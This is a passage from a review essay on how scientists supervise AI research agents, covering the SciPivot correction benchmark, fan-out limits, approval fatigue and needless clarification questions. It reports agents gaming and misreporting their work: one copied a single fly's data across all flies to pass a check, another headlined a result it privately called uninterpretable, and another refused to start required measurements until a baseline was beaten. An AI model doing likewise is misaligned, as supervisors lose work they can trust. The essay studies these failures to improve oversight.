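Claude Opus 4.7 had to retrain a small language model on pairs of answers, with one marked as better in each pair. The score was the share of unseen pairs on which training had shifted the model toward the better answer. An untrained model scores 0.5 by definition. The agent ran unattended for about eight hours and attempted 50 experiments, five of which failed to start. The result it kept scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training. The agent had reached 0.508 once but could not reproduce that score.

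A researcher then opened an ordinary session with the same model, showed it the results of all 50 experiments, and asked it to review them and propose something new. Claude suggested training a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, and using only the pairs in which one answer was clearly better. This scored 0.628, and a version with a larger add-on scored 0.648. The human input took about five minutes.

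Prolific then had 305 people compare answers from the five models, without knowing which model had written which. They made 1,507 choices.

| Model | Automatic score | Wins against the untrained model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.464 | 52.7% | 44.2–61.0% |
| Best recipe from the unattended run | 0.492 | 52.1% | 43.2–60.8% |
| First recipe from the steered session | 0.628 | 66.4% | 57.6–74.2% |
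| Second recipe from the steered session | 0.648 | 59.7% | 50.9–67.9% |

Using human judges strengthens the evidence, because they did not use the score the agent had been trying to raise. The improvement in the first steered recipe looks real. The improvement in the second is less certain, because the lower end of its interval is already close to 50 per cent and the true intervals are probably wider than reported. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the intervals seem to treat their choices as independent.

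It is much less clear that the human caused the improvement. The steered session began with the results of 50 experiments, while the unattended run started with none. The steered session was also a conversation about the whole project, instead of a loop that considered one experiment at a time. Prolific did not try a fresh session with an automatic message, or give the loop the same summary of its results. The comparison also has only one run of each kind.

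The researcher supplied no technical idea. After its tenth experiment, the agent had listed the add-on method as worth trying, but it ignored the method for the next 40. Prolific acknowledges that anyone with experience of running agents could have written the prompt, and proposes building such reviews into the loop at regular intervals. If that worked, the researcher would need to spend the five minutes only once. The equally general suggestion in *Pando* had a similar effect.

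Prolific's experiment tried human input at only one point, after the loop had finished, so its conclusion that "placement matters more than effort" goes beyond the evidence. Testing placement would require sending the same message after, say, 10, 25 and 40 experiments and comparing each result with that of a run without the message.

*RSI-Master* (2026) describes a somewhat cleaner comparison, in which an expert advised an agent partway through a project to improve a model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The original run continued without the advice, so both versions shared the same history until then. The advised version reached 26.67 per cent within 1.65 hours, while the other was still at 23.33 per cent after its full 12 hours. The test has 30 questions, so the difference is one correct answer. The design is good, but it would take many such pairs to show that the expert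 made a difference.

### From short tasks to long campaigns

All these experiments are short compared with the campaigns in earlier sections. A social-science run took 20 to 25 minutes, and the unattended loop took a working day. The timing of an intervention probably matters more in a campaign of several weeks, because an early mistake can invalidate all the later work that depends on it. If Schwartz had caught the wrong central formula in the first week, his agent would have had far less to repair.

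People still need to save some attention for later in a campaign. Nguyen could not have written the decisive hint in advance, because the problem became visible only after 24 sessions of good progress. Prepared guidance works for problems someone can foresee, such as an experiment too large for its budget, but a scripted expert cannot help with the unexpected problems that a long campaign also produces.

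A supervisor who must approve every step can read all 23 stages of a small project, though it is tedious. Doing the same in the copper-zinc campaign would have meant reading more than 13,000 tool calls, and a supervisor with limited time would soon start approving them unread. The short experiments can't show how much damage unread approvals do, since one used a script and another did not measure attention.

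*pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes a system for research in machine-learning theory, lists requirements for a convincing evaluation, including repeated runs on several kinds of task, a log of every human steering act, and experts to judge the results. Repeating a whole two-month campaign is hardly practical, but researchers could restart one from a few points, as in the test of the hydrologist's correction, and assign some of the restarted runs to supervisors who don't know how the original ended.

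## Testing whether models can make the supervisor's corrections

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a supervisor's corrections, using records from about six months of supervised research. Senior researchers ran language-model agents on 26 projects in six fields, from robot control to biological imaging, and repeatedly corrected the agents' plans. These corrections were used to build SciPivot, a benchmark of 248 cases. In each case, a model chooses between the agent's original plan and the corrected one. When the models could read the project record, four of the five chose the agent's original plan more often.

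### How a correction becomes a test case

Each case starts from a researcher's message or a change to the human instructions in the project's files. Grok 4.6, a model from xAI, searched the project's full history for the plan the agent had been about to follow. It then wrote the corrected plan, using the researcher's message and the project's later findings. Its instructions excluded administrative changes and any correction it could not link to an error.

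The model under test gets the two plans in the same format, along with the project's code, logs and progress notes as they stood before the correction. It can read files but cannot run experiments or go online, and it isn't told which plan is the corrected one. Choosing the corrected plan counts as right. Each model answers every case twice, with the order of the plans swapped the second time, so guessing gives about 50 per cent. The swap is necessary because order affects the answers. Without the project record, Claude Opus 5 picked the corrected plan 74 per cent of the time when it came second and 44 per cent when it came first.

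### A score of zero out of 480

One project studied whether a language model improves when text passes through the same part of it several times. The agent first needed test questions at several levels of difficulty for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. On three groups of programming problems, that model solved 0 out of 480. Because earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault, according to a progress note, the agent proposed trying a model with 2 billion parameters.

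A score of exactly zero is suspicious. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, the probability that it fails all 480 is 0.99^480, or 0.8 per cent. Either the small model was very bad at programming or the measurement was broken. The senior researcher told the agent to keep the small model and look for suitable questions. A later audit found that the scorer had graded the model's raw text without extracting the answers, a fault that moving to a larger model would not have fixed. When the team regraded the same text, 70 of the 480 answers were right.

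The benchmark makes this correction look more insightful than it was. Its "corrected" plan includes a repair to the scoring fault, but the researcher apparently had not found that fault and had only kept the small model. The repair also did not solve the agent's original problem, because the same four gaps in its set of questions remained.

The corrected plan includes a rule to stop whenever a whole group of questions scores zero. A program could enforce this rule, and it might have exposed the fault without an expert.

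### Four parameters fixed by habit

In another project, the agent had to fit six parameters of a cloth simulator to recorded motion. It held four at zero and searched for the best values of the other two. All ten of its best fits lay in the same corner of the search range. The agent proposed searching that range more finely.

A best fit at the edge of the allowed range often means that better values lie outside it, or that the free parameters are compensating for something missing from the model. Suppose someone fits y = bx, with b capped at 2, to data that follow y = 5 + x for x between 1 and 3. The best fit will be b = 2, and trying more values below 2 will never reveal the missing 5.

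The senior researcher pointed out that the lack of fitted values for the four parameters was no reason to set them to zero, and told the agent to fit all six and keep the two-parameter fit for comparison. A careful reader could have found the problem, because the project's proposal listed positive values for all six. The zeros came from the agent's earlier runs, and repetition had made them look like a rule. Claude Opus 5 called them a "standing, human-authorized restriction".

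With five models and two orders, each case has ten answers. The models chose the corrected plan in only one of the ten answers for the cloth, compared with seven of ten for the scorer. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the six-parameter fit worked, so the only support for the cloth correction is the argument for it.

### Six kinds of misjudgment

Sun and colleagues sort the cases by the judgment that the agent got wrong.

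| Category | Cases | What the agent does wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 123 | Starts costly runs before basic checks, or runs experiments too small to answer the question |
| Focus | 122 | Tests a different claim, or improves a proxy |
| Anomaly awareness | 88 | Overlooks suspicious results that call for a check |
| Adapting | 65 | Keeps a hypothesis or method after results that should have changed it |
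| Evidence sufficiency | 47 | Declares success or failure too early |
| Repetition | 4 | Repeats work whose answer is already available |

The counts add up to 449 because many cases fall into more than one category. The scorer case, for example, could count as both overlooking an anomaly and planning a costly run too soon.

Some of the planned runs were too large and others were too short. In one project, the agent proposed starting with 200 items per condition, although a software fault had already forced the team to discard an earlier full-size run. The corrected plan began with 20. In another project, the agent proposed three training runs of 1,000 steps each, which was too short to tell whether the method had failed or needed more training. The corrected plan used one run of 8,000 steps. A standing instruction to start small would have helped the first project but harmed the second.

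In the cloth project, for example, the agent lost focus on the aim, which was to learn how the parameters change with the simulation's resolution. It refused to start measuring this until its predictions had beaten a baseline. The researcher told it to start measuring and to use the baseline only to judge the size of the error.

### The scores

The table shows how often each model chose the corrected plan. The first two columns of figures are for medium reasoning effort, and the last gives each model's best result with the record at any effort setting.

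| | With the record | Without the record | Best with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% | 37.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Mean of the five models | 39.2% | 55.8% | – |
| Fresh researchers | 73.4% | – | – |

The fresh researchers were 13 doctoral students and postdocs who had never seen the projects. They chose the corrected plan in 182 of the 248 cases (73%, plus or minus five or six percentage points). In 49 cases, all five models chose the agent's plan in both orders.

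More reasoning effort made little difference. Between the lowest and highest settings, four models gained one to six points and Sol lost seven. The choice of model mattered much more. OpenAI released Sol in July 2026 and Astra in September, and Astra scored 24 points higher than Sol when both had the record. A finding that models cannot supply a supervisor's judgment may be outdated within months.

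### How an agent's notes can mislead the next reader

Surprisingly, all five models did worse with more information, although for Astra the difference could be chance. Sun and colleagues point out that the record contains the agent's explanations as well as its observations, and that some of the explanations are wrong. In the scorer case, Opus read that the agent had ruled out a scoring fault and accepted this without checking the code. Anthropic's advice to keep a list of failed approaches carries the same risk, because later sessions may never revisit a true explanation that was wrongly ruled out.

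The models preferred the agent's plan only when they could read the record. When they saw the two plans alone, they slightly preferred the corrected one. Sun and colleagues also suggest that models prefer the agent's plan because it is the kind of plan a model would write, but these results show that this cannot be the main reason.

The drop may have other causes. The record is long, and models often use long texts poorly. The agent's plan also follows naturally from its own notes, and in the cloth case Opus defended it as "the direct continuation of the actual live plan". A model may also keep to a restriction because it wrongly believes that a human imposed it. Keeping to the restriction is reasonable given that belief, and clearer labels in the record might prevent the mistake.

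The size of the drop is probably exaggerated, too, because the team kept cases in which the models' answers varied, and some of those answers came with the record and some without. Cases in which the record changed the answers were therefore more likely to be kept. This selection does not explain why the record lowered the scores, because the team would also have kept cases in which it helped. In one such case, a simulated support barely moved when its stiffness changed 32-fold. The models chose to check the simulation first in all ten answers with the record and in seven of ten without it.

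A cleaner test would remove the agent's conclusions from the record and leave the code and raw results. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, made a related comparison with three smaller models on household, shopping and simple science tasks. They describe how a mistaken rule can outlive its own deletion:

1. The agent derives a wrong rule from its experience and stores it.
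2. The rule influences what the agent does in later tasks.
3. The agent draws lessons from those tasks and arrives at the same wrong rule again.

Averaged over all models and tasks, agents that stored only records of what had happened succeeded in about 54 per cent of new tasks, compared with 49 per cent for agents that stored only the rules they had derived and 41 per cent for agents without memory. The best method succeeded in 60 per cent. It kept the records, wrote new guidance for a task when that seemed useful, and discarded it afterwards. This supports storing results separately from conclusions, but the tasks are far simpler than a research campaign. The evidence for the cycle is also only an association between earlier and later rules.

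### Asking the models to think again

Sun and colleagues then twice asked each model to reconsider its answer, without telling it whether its answer was right. The five models gave 2,480 answers at each stage.

| | Right before | Repaired | Broken | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 971 (39.2%) | 422 | 302 | 1,091 (44.0%) |
| Second review | 1,091 (44.0%) | 264 | 305 | 1,050 (42.3%) |

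The first review looks useful, with a gain of 4.8 points. But it repaired 28 per cent of the wrong answers and broke 31 per cent of the right ones. Accuracy rose only because the models had more wrong answers to begin with. If a is the share of right answers before the review, these rates change it by

0.28(1 − a) − 0.31a

which is negative once a exceeds about 47 per cent. A model that started at 60 per cent and switched at the same rates would lose about seven points.

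The rates differ between models, and nearly all of the gain came from Terra. Its score rose from 29.2 to 52.0 per cent, adding about 113 of the 120 additional right answers. A model that decided by coin toss at the review would also score about 50 per cent, so the rise is weak evidence of better judgment. After the second review, Terra's score fell to 42.7 per cent.

The scorer case shows how a model can abandon a correct answer. Opus first chose the larger model. At the first review, it noticed that it had trusted the progress note and switched to the corrected plan. At the second review, it argued that the scorer must be sound because another set of programming problems had produced scores above zero with an "identical" procedure. The code shows that the procedures differed. Opus had the code available at both reviews, but nothing required it to compare the procedures.

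Reconsidering an answer works much better when the model can check it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this on problems where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These are hard to solve but easy to check. Reconsidering removed about 66 per cent of the errors on average, and at most 2.1 per cent of all answers went from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75 per cent of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 per cent from right to wrong. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between mathematics, where 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong, and crosswords, where the numbers were 5,380 and 5,004.

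Choosing a research plan is more like the crosswords, since no quick check shows which plan is better. Nguyen's generic prompt to reconsider the design of the cosmology code had also failed. In a real project, though, an agent could often create a check by giving the scorer one answer known to be right and seeing whether it passed. The rules of SciPivot did not allow this.

### What the scores can and cannot support

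The 39.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often models judge research decisions correctly, because Sun and colleagues selected the cases using earlier answers from the same five models. They collected 120 answers to each candidate case and, with four exceptions, kept only cases in which both plans had received a minimum share of the answers.

The benchmark includes only cases on which the models disagreed, so its score can differ widely from their accuracy on all the candidate cases. Suppose there were 1,000 candidates, the models disagreed on 250, and 40 per cent of their answers to those were right. If they were unanimously right on 700 of the others and unanimously wrong on 50, their overall accuracy would be 80 per cent. If they were instead unanimously right on 50 and unanimously wrong on 700, it would be 15 per cent. The benchmark would show 40 per cent either way. The candidates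 were also all decisions that a researcher had wanted to change, so the benchmark leaves out the agents' ordinary, sound plans.

The selection also makes the comparison with people unequal, because the team dropped cases that all the models found easy but not cases that people found easy. If most of the dropped cases were easy, the models' scores fell more than the people's.

The researchers also had an agent assistant that could explain the record and the differences between the plans. By default this was Terra, which on its own chose the agent's plan about seven times in ten. The researchers evidently did not just follow Terra's choices, but their score is still for people working with an assistant. They had also been told about the study, and if they knew that one plan came from a human correction, they had a clue that the models lacked. They rejected the corrected plan in about a quarter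 of the cases, so some of the agents' plans may have been defensible.

A model wrote the cases, which could also bias the results. In a small pilot, three models each wrote up the same 13 decisions. Grok did no better on its own versions, so favouritism is unlikely, but the wording seems to matter. Without the record, Astra chose the corrected plan 54 per cent of the time in its own versions and 77 per cent of the time in Opus's, though each figure is based on only 26 answers.

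The supervisor is also always right in SciPivot, because the cases include only corrections that Grok could link to an error. Real advice is less reliable, as the chip-design and X-ray projects showed. A model trained to prefer the human's plan, as Sun and colleagues propose, might learn to accept bad advice too. Adding cases where the agent was right and the researcher was wrong would guard against this.

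Choosing between two plans is also easier than noticing that a plan needs to change. In a live campaign nobody gives the agent the better alternative, so even Astra's score probably overstates how often it would have found the correction unaided. The same limit applies to the fresh researchers, so their score is not evidence that they could have supervised the projects.

In June 2026, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) presented a research system in *AGON* under the slogan "machines scale, humans steer". All seven later worked on SciPivot. They listed failures that, in their view, only a human scientist could notice. In one, a simulated robot never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, yet the system recorded every attempt as completed normally. But Astra chose the corrected plan in 72.2 per cent of SciPivot's anomaly cases, so at least some models can recognise such problems when someone describes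 the alternative. *AGON* treats the boundary between human and machine roles as temporary.

Outsiders cannot yet repeat the main test. Sun and colleagues have released the plans and the answers, but the project records are still to come.

### Ignored evidence and unheeded warnings

Two larger studies looked at agents' mistakes without using a supervisor's corrections. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight domains, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown metal ions. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all older than the models in SciPivot. A model then labelled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on. In 68 per cent of these runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. The agent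 revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26 per cent.

The 68 per cent is not an error rate, because much of the output in procedural tasks, such as running a simulation, probably needs no response. Ignored results were most common in these tasks, at 82 per cent, and the agents performed best there. The 60 per cent for tasks that depend on testing hypotheses is more worrying, because the agents performed worse on them.

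The same study found some evidence that inherited mistakes do not always mislead agents. In procedural tasks, success rates hardly changed when agents started with steps from an earlier failed run.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around a model cannot fix its reasoning. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability explained 41.4 per cent of the variation they could account for, and the surrounding software 1.5 per cent. But they compared only two simple ways of connecting a model to its tools, and neither included a separate reviewer like the auditor agent that caught the confounded formate claim.

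By contrast, the newer models that Fei and colleagues studied in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* usually noticed the critical flaw but did not act on it. One agent claimed that a simple model for predicting a building's heating and cooling load had beaten a neural network by 22.4 per cent. But the neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its own review that the main finding was "uninterpretable". Retraining the network would have taken a one-line change, but the agent still opened the abstract with the 22.4 per cent figure.

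Another agent had to estimate physical parameters in six problems and was scored on its average across them. It identified the problem that was lowering the average most, with a score of −12.1. After one failed attempt to improve that score, the agent turned to a problem it had already solved well and raised its score from 0.38 to 0.79. This added 0.07 to the average, whereas halving the deficit on the worst problem would have added about 1.

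In both studies, carrying out the work was not the main difficulty. Software and execution faults made up only 7.9 per cent of the failures that Fei and colleagues recorded. In the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, carrying out the work was easier than finding a new approach once results had contradicted the agents' hypotheses.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether agents notice what is wrong. This may be partly because Fei and colleagues gave their agents a separate stage for reviewing their own reports, which makes them more likely to list flaws, while Ríos-García and colleagues looked at what agents did with evidence as they worked. An agent could easily ignore a result while working, mention it in a review and still not act on it. Astra's scores in SciPivot also suggest that recognising a fault is easier than deciding what to do. It chose the corrected plan in 72.2 per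 cent of anomaly cases, but in only 56.1 per cent of planning cases and 54.9 per cent of focus cases.

The distinction affects what kind of supervision an agent needs. If the agent has already written down the flaw, the automatic refusal that Fei and colleagues propose may be enough. A program could also compare the current plan with the original proposal, which would have revealed the four zeros in the cloth project. But as they point out, no such check can help when the agent never considered the right alternative and it appears nowhere in the record. A person or another model then has to think of it.

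## How much agent work one scientist can oversee

A supervisor can suggest a missing alternative only after finding out what the agent has been doing. That takes time, which limits how many agents one scientist can supervise. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes this work based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The team there was testing whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks by methods that scientists would accept. Because these were benchmark tasks rather than new research, the team already knew roughly the right answers, an advantage that most supervisors lack.

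### Auditing: one fly for the whole group

One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. Tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to compute each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. It produced a tidy file with values close enough to the reference to pass.

The team reviewed the agent's steps and found that the agent had used one fly's data for all the flies. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the average was about right. But nobody could use the analysis to judge whether flies in general respond to the light, because copies of one fly contain no information about how much flies differ.

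The audit caught an error that the output check had missed, though a better output check might have caught it too. If the task had also asked for the spread between flies, the copies would have given zero. A second set of videos would probably also have exposed the shortcut, just as more test points might have exposed the constant 0.27 in Nguyen's project. But someone has to think of such checks in advance, while a person reading the agent's steps can notice a shortcut that nobody expected.

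Auditing agents can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Even with a complete log, an auditor may not be able to tell why an agent chose a tool or dropped a constraint. Asking the agent afterwards is unreliable, because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong.

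### Monitoring: a plot that looks right

In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). It had to carry out several steps in order:

1. Turn the tracked positions of the leg tips into speeds.
2. Smooth the speeds, so that noise does not make the labels flicker.
3. Apply a rule, such as calling any speed above 20 millimetres per second a swing.
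4. Keep only the periods when the fly is walking, since a grooming fly also moves its legs.

Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if one line does not rise as the other falls, something has already gone wrong.

He also described an error that this plot would miss. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts at one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one frame. If each stance or swing lasts ten frames, one label in ten is wrong, but the curves look the same. Artificial data in which the leg lifts at a known frame would reveal the shift.

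Passi and Singh present this case as real-time monitoring, but the team examined the agents' outputs and logs only after each run. The case shows which signals a scientist might look for, but not whether anyone can keep up with a running agent. The X-ray experiments of Luthra and colleagues are better evidence on that point, because the scientist spotted wrongly spaced measurements in a plot while the experiment was still running. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few such telling signals rather than a scrolling log of everything the agent does.

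### Steering: how much to say in advance

The team also debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent would only have to assemble it.

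This worry applies mainly to benchmarks. A scientist who wants a correct result has no reason to hide the method from the agent, but writing everything down takes time, especially when it includes steps that seem too obvious to mention, such as using all the flies. The agent fills any gaps in the guidance with its own assumptions, but a scientist who gives too much guidance might as well have done the work.

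In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt made it generate more text, which cost more. Ryo had expected the minimal prompt to produce more text because it left the agent more to explore. The experiment was too small to show how much guidance is best.

Passi and Singh conclude that supervisors can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it does and have real control over it. This is sensible, but they illustrate the conclusion with cases rather than test it, and they do not report how often each kind of error occurred or how long the scientists took to find it.

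### The arithmetic of attention

Robotics researchers have a simple measure of how many machines one person can operate, called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, defines it as

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with the robot. While one robot works unattended, the operator can attend to NT/IT others, so one operator can oversee NT/IT + 1 robots in total.

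Suppose a research agent can work alone for eight hours and then needs a 20-minute decision. While it works, a scientist has time to make decisions for 24 other agents, so one scientist could supervise 25 if they already knew what each agent had done. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests a display for supervising drones, counts the time needed to regain an overview of the situation as part of the interaction. Pilots took about 33 seconds to take manual control of a drone, plus five to reorient themselves. A scientist might need two hours to understand eight hours of an agent's research.

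| What the scientist does at each interaction | Time | Agents per scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Approves without reading | 1 minute | 481 |
| Decides, already knowing the record | 20 minutes | 25 |
| Reads for one hour, then decides | 1 hour 20 minutes | 7 |
| Reads and decides within two hours | 2 hours | 5 |
| Reads for two hours, then decides | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4.4 |

In the last row, reading takes 86 per cent of the interaction time. Cutting the decision from 20 minutes to five would raise the fan-out only from 4.4 to 4.8, while halving the reading would raise it to 7. The fan-out is lower still when the scientist reads more closely. Schwartz's checking took about four hours a day, so he could have supervised two such calculations in an eight-hour day if he did nothing else.

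Nobody has measured how many research agents one person can oversee at once (the fan-out), so these figures are only illustrations. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises earlier experiments with simulated robots, in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though the limit depended heavily on the task. On the website of the Swedish research institute RISE, Adomaitis mentions a colleague who can have seven agent terminals open at once, which may be more than he can follow.

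### What the formula leaves out

The most serious weakness, listed in the first row of the table, is that an error nobody notices takes no interaction time, so a careless supervisor gets the highest fan-out. A laboratory that rewarded scientists for the number of agents they supervised would encourage them to stop reading the agents' output.

Neglect time is also hard to establish for research. A drone pilot gets a warning before a collision, but a research agent can keep working long after its work has become unsound. Nguyen's agent spent 33 sessions on a design that could not succeed. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a draft, without asking for permission. Those hours are the agents' running time, and their neglect time may be much shorter.

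The formula also uses averages, but agents may need attention at the same moment. If 25 agents finish together and each needs 20 minutes, the last one waits eight hours. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, estimates that ten robots would occupy a shared operator for between 9 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It notes that such averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot might wait. A scientist with 25 agents would be busy all the time, so every delay would hold up an agent.

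Finally, fan-out treats the agents as independent. DeBardeleben points out that every project in a group can look plausible on its own while all rest on the same mistaken assumption. A scientist who carefully reads 25 reports one at a time could still miss the shared mistake.

### Routine approval and loss of practice

The quality of a supervisor's attention may also fall. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, but still has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when judgment is hardest.

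Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": an agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than a person can read them, and it keeps asking for approval. Most requests are harmless, so the person learns to approve them quickly without much thought, and then finds it hard to switch back to careful reasoning for the one request that matters. They call this approval fatigue.

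The paper cites a study in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Either assumption would have let the single-fly analysis through. The paper also warns that because companies use people's responses to train models, careless approvals could teach later agents that poor work is acceptable.

Better agents could make the problem worse, as Passi and Singh also note. Suppose a scientist reads five reports a day, spending two hours on each. If one report in five contains a serious error, there is one error to find each day on average. If only one in 200 does, there is one about every eight working weeks, or every 400 hours of reading. Few people would stay attentive for that long, and the reading may not be worth their time unless a missed error would do serious harm.

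Mitchell and colleagues' argument is plausible, but most of their evidence is indirect. Their position paper draws much of it from programming, writing and older forms of automation. None of the research projects described so far measured whether a supervisor's judgment declined. Many of the nine approvals in the copper-zinc campaign could have been routine, but its record doesn't show how carefully people made them. Anthropic's usage data are partly evidence against such a decline. Experienced users approved more steps without reading them but also interrupted more often, so they may have learned where to look. The two critical accounts are not independent, because Passi co-wrote both.

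Proposed remedies include training people to recognise fatigue, rotating supervisors and adding pauses at important decisions. DeBardeleben also describes an idea from aviation and nuclear control, which is to keep some steps manual so that people continue to practise them. In research, he is most concerned about junior scientists, who learn to spot odd results by handling instruments, failed runs and imperfect data. Agents may take over much of that work. Keeping some of it manual would take time, so a laboratory would have to accept fewer results now to train future supervisors.

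Passi and Singh add that an organisation shouldn't hold someone responsible for an agent without giving that person the time and authority to stop it. Otherwise, the supervisor is there mainly to take the blame. They call this a "moral crumple zone", a term the researcher Madeleine Elish took from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

### Needless questions

Models can waste a supervisor's attention by asking for clarification when a request is already clear. For example, a user might write "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and the model asks which draft, although only one is addressed to Sam. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) reports needless questions on 82 to 93 per cent of clear requests.

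That figure comes from models the researchers selected because they often asked needless questions but sometimes acted directly. Only five of 13 model families qualified. All five were small, and one of them, Phi-4, asked needlessly only about 36 per cent of the time. The task also had only three items to choose from. The figure therefore does not describe research agents, which seem to ask too few questions. Emami and colleagues' agent asked one question in ten tasks, and the agent in the X-ray experiments that asked before changing a sample's name was an exception.

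In four of the five model families, the model's internal activity showed that it had recognised the request as clear, but it asked for clarification anyway. Zavattari and colleagues therefore altered that activity whenever the model was about to ask about a request it had recognised as clear. In tests on two models, Qwen and gemma, with a program playing the supervisor, this removed most of the supervisor's workload on both. The table shows the results for Qwen on three sets of 200 requests.

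| | Interventions per 200 requests |
|---|---|
| Original model | 65–72 |
| Told in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions | 66–82 |
| Internal activity altered | 0–9 |

The written instruction made matters worse, so adding a line to a prompt to save attention can have the opposite effect. The internal change kept nearly all the justified questions, though the model acted without asking on a few more unclear requests. A scientist who uses a commercial model over the internet cannot make this change, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

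The study also defines a supervisor's burden:

B = (W + 2I) / N

N is the number of requests, W the number the supervisor watches and I the number of interventions. If someone watches 100 of 200 requests and intervenes in 30, the burden is 0.8. Failures on unwatched requests add nothing to the burden, the same gap as in fan-out. Zavattari and colleagues therefore also counted all failures, watched or not. Total failures fell from 86–95 per 200 requests to 16–24, so the supervisor's burden did not fall merely because more errors went unseen.

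Research agents waste human attention in other ways, such as through needless audits in the chip-design projects. Zhu and colleagues report similar problems in five working environments from the placement project alone. Attempts to make agents more careful can therefore use up the attention they were meant to save.

### Displays that choose what to read

When there are too many papers to read, a display might help a scientist choose among them. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, present one for large collections of AI-written papers. They tried it on the first 103 papers from FARS, a system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. A scientist who took that long to review each paper would have to work around the clock to keep up.

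AIMC groups the papers by topic, charts the weaknesses that reviewers mention and plots each paper's novelty against its quality. The quality score comes from an automated reviewer. The novelty score depends on how rare a paper's keywords are in the collection. If a paper's three keywords occur in one, two and four papers, its score is the average of 1, ½ and ¼, or about 0.58. An ordinary paper with unusual keywords could therefore get a high novelty score.

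The display relies on automated reviews, so a paper may appear among the most promising if the reviewer misses a flaw like the single-fly shortcut. About three-quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the scores don't separate most of them well. In AIMC's analysis, low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons and too little statistical testing, but the same reviews supplied both the scores and the criticisms, so some link is expected. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and the reviews could compound, and they intend AIMC to guide expert reading, not replace it.

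No evidence from working scientists supports either of these aids. Zavattari and colleagues used people only to check the simulated supervisor's verdicts and the reported reductions, and domain experts have not formally evaluated AIMC.

*Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes a system that researchers built for their own field, recommendation software. They report that the hands-on time once needed for one idea now covers more than a dozen. Much of the time saved used to go to implementing, launching and monitoring experiments, which took hours to days per idea. The system can also run without human checkpoints, but the developers warn that this may use computing time on weaker ideas. They prefer this mode only for low-risk ideas and once the system's written procedures have matured.

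### What scientists want to verify

In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory known as Ai2, published interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, many of them welcomed help with large datasets, code and paperwork, but a correct final answer was not enough for them. They wanted to know

- whether the cited publications support the agent's claims, which several of them check in the originals
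- whether the agent left out studies that contradict a favoured hypothesis
- whether it followed the method they had asked for
- which files and confidential data it opened.

The second item probably takes the most work to check. A log lists the papers an agent read but not the ones it should have found, so the scientist has to know the literature or search it again. The last item should take much less, because a program can compare the files an agent opened with a list of permitted ones. Ai2 proposes building tests, with scientists' help, for several of these concerns.

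Some of the scientists also worried about losing expertise. One early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to teach future students. Another asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from it.

The interviewees came from a network that Ai2 had built through an earlier survey, and 17 people cannot represent scientists in general. Ai2 also develops AI tools for research and has an interest in what would make scientists trust them. The scientists said what they want to check, but they might check less with 25 agents waiting.

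### A bottleneck or the scientist's job

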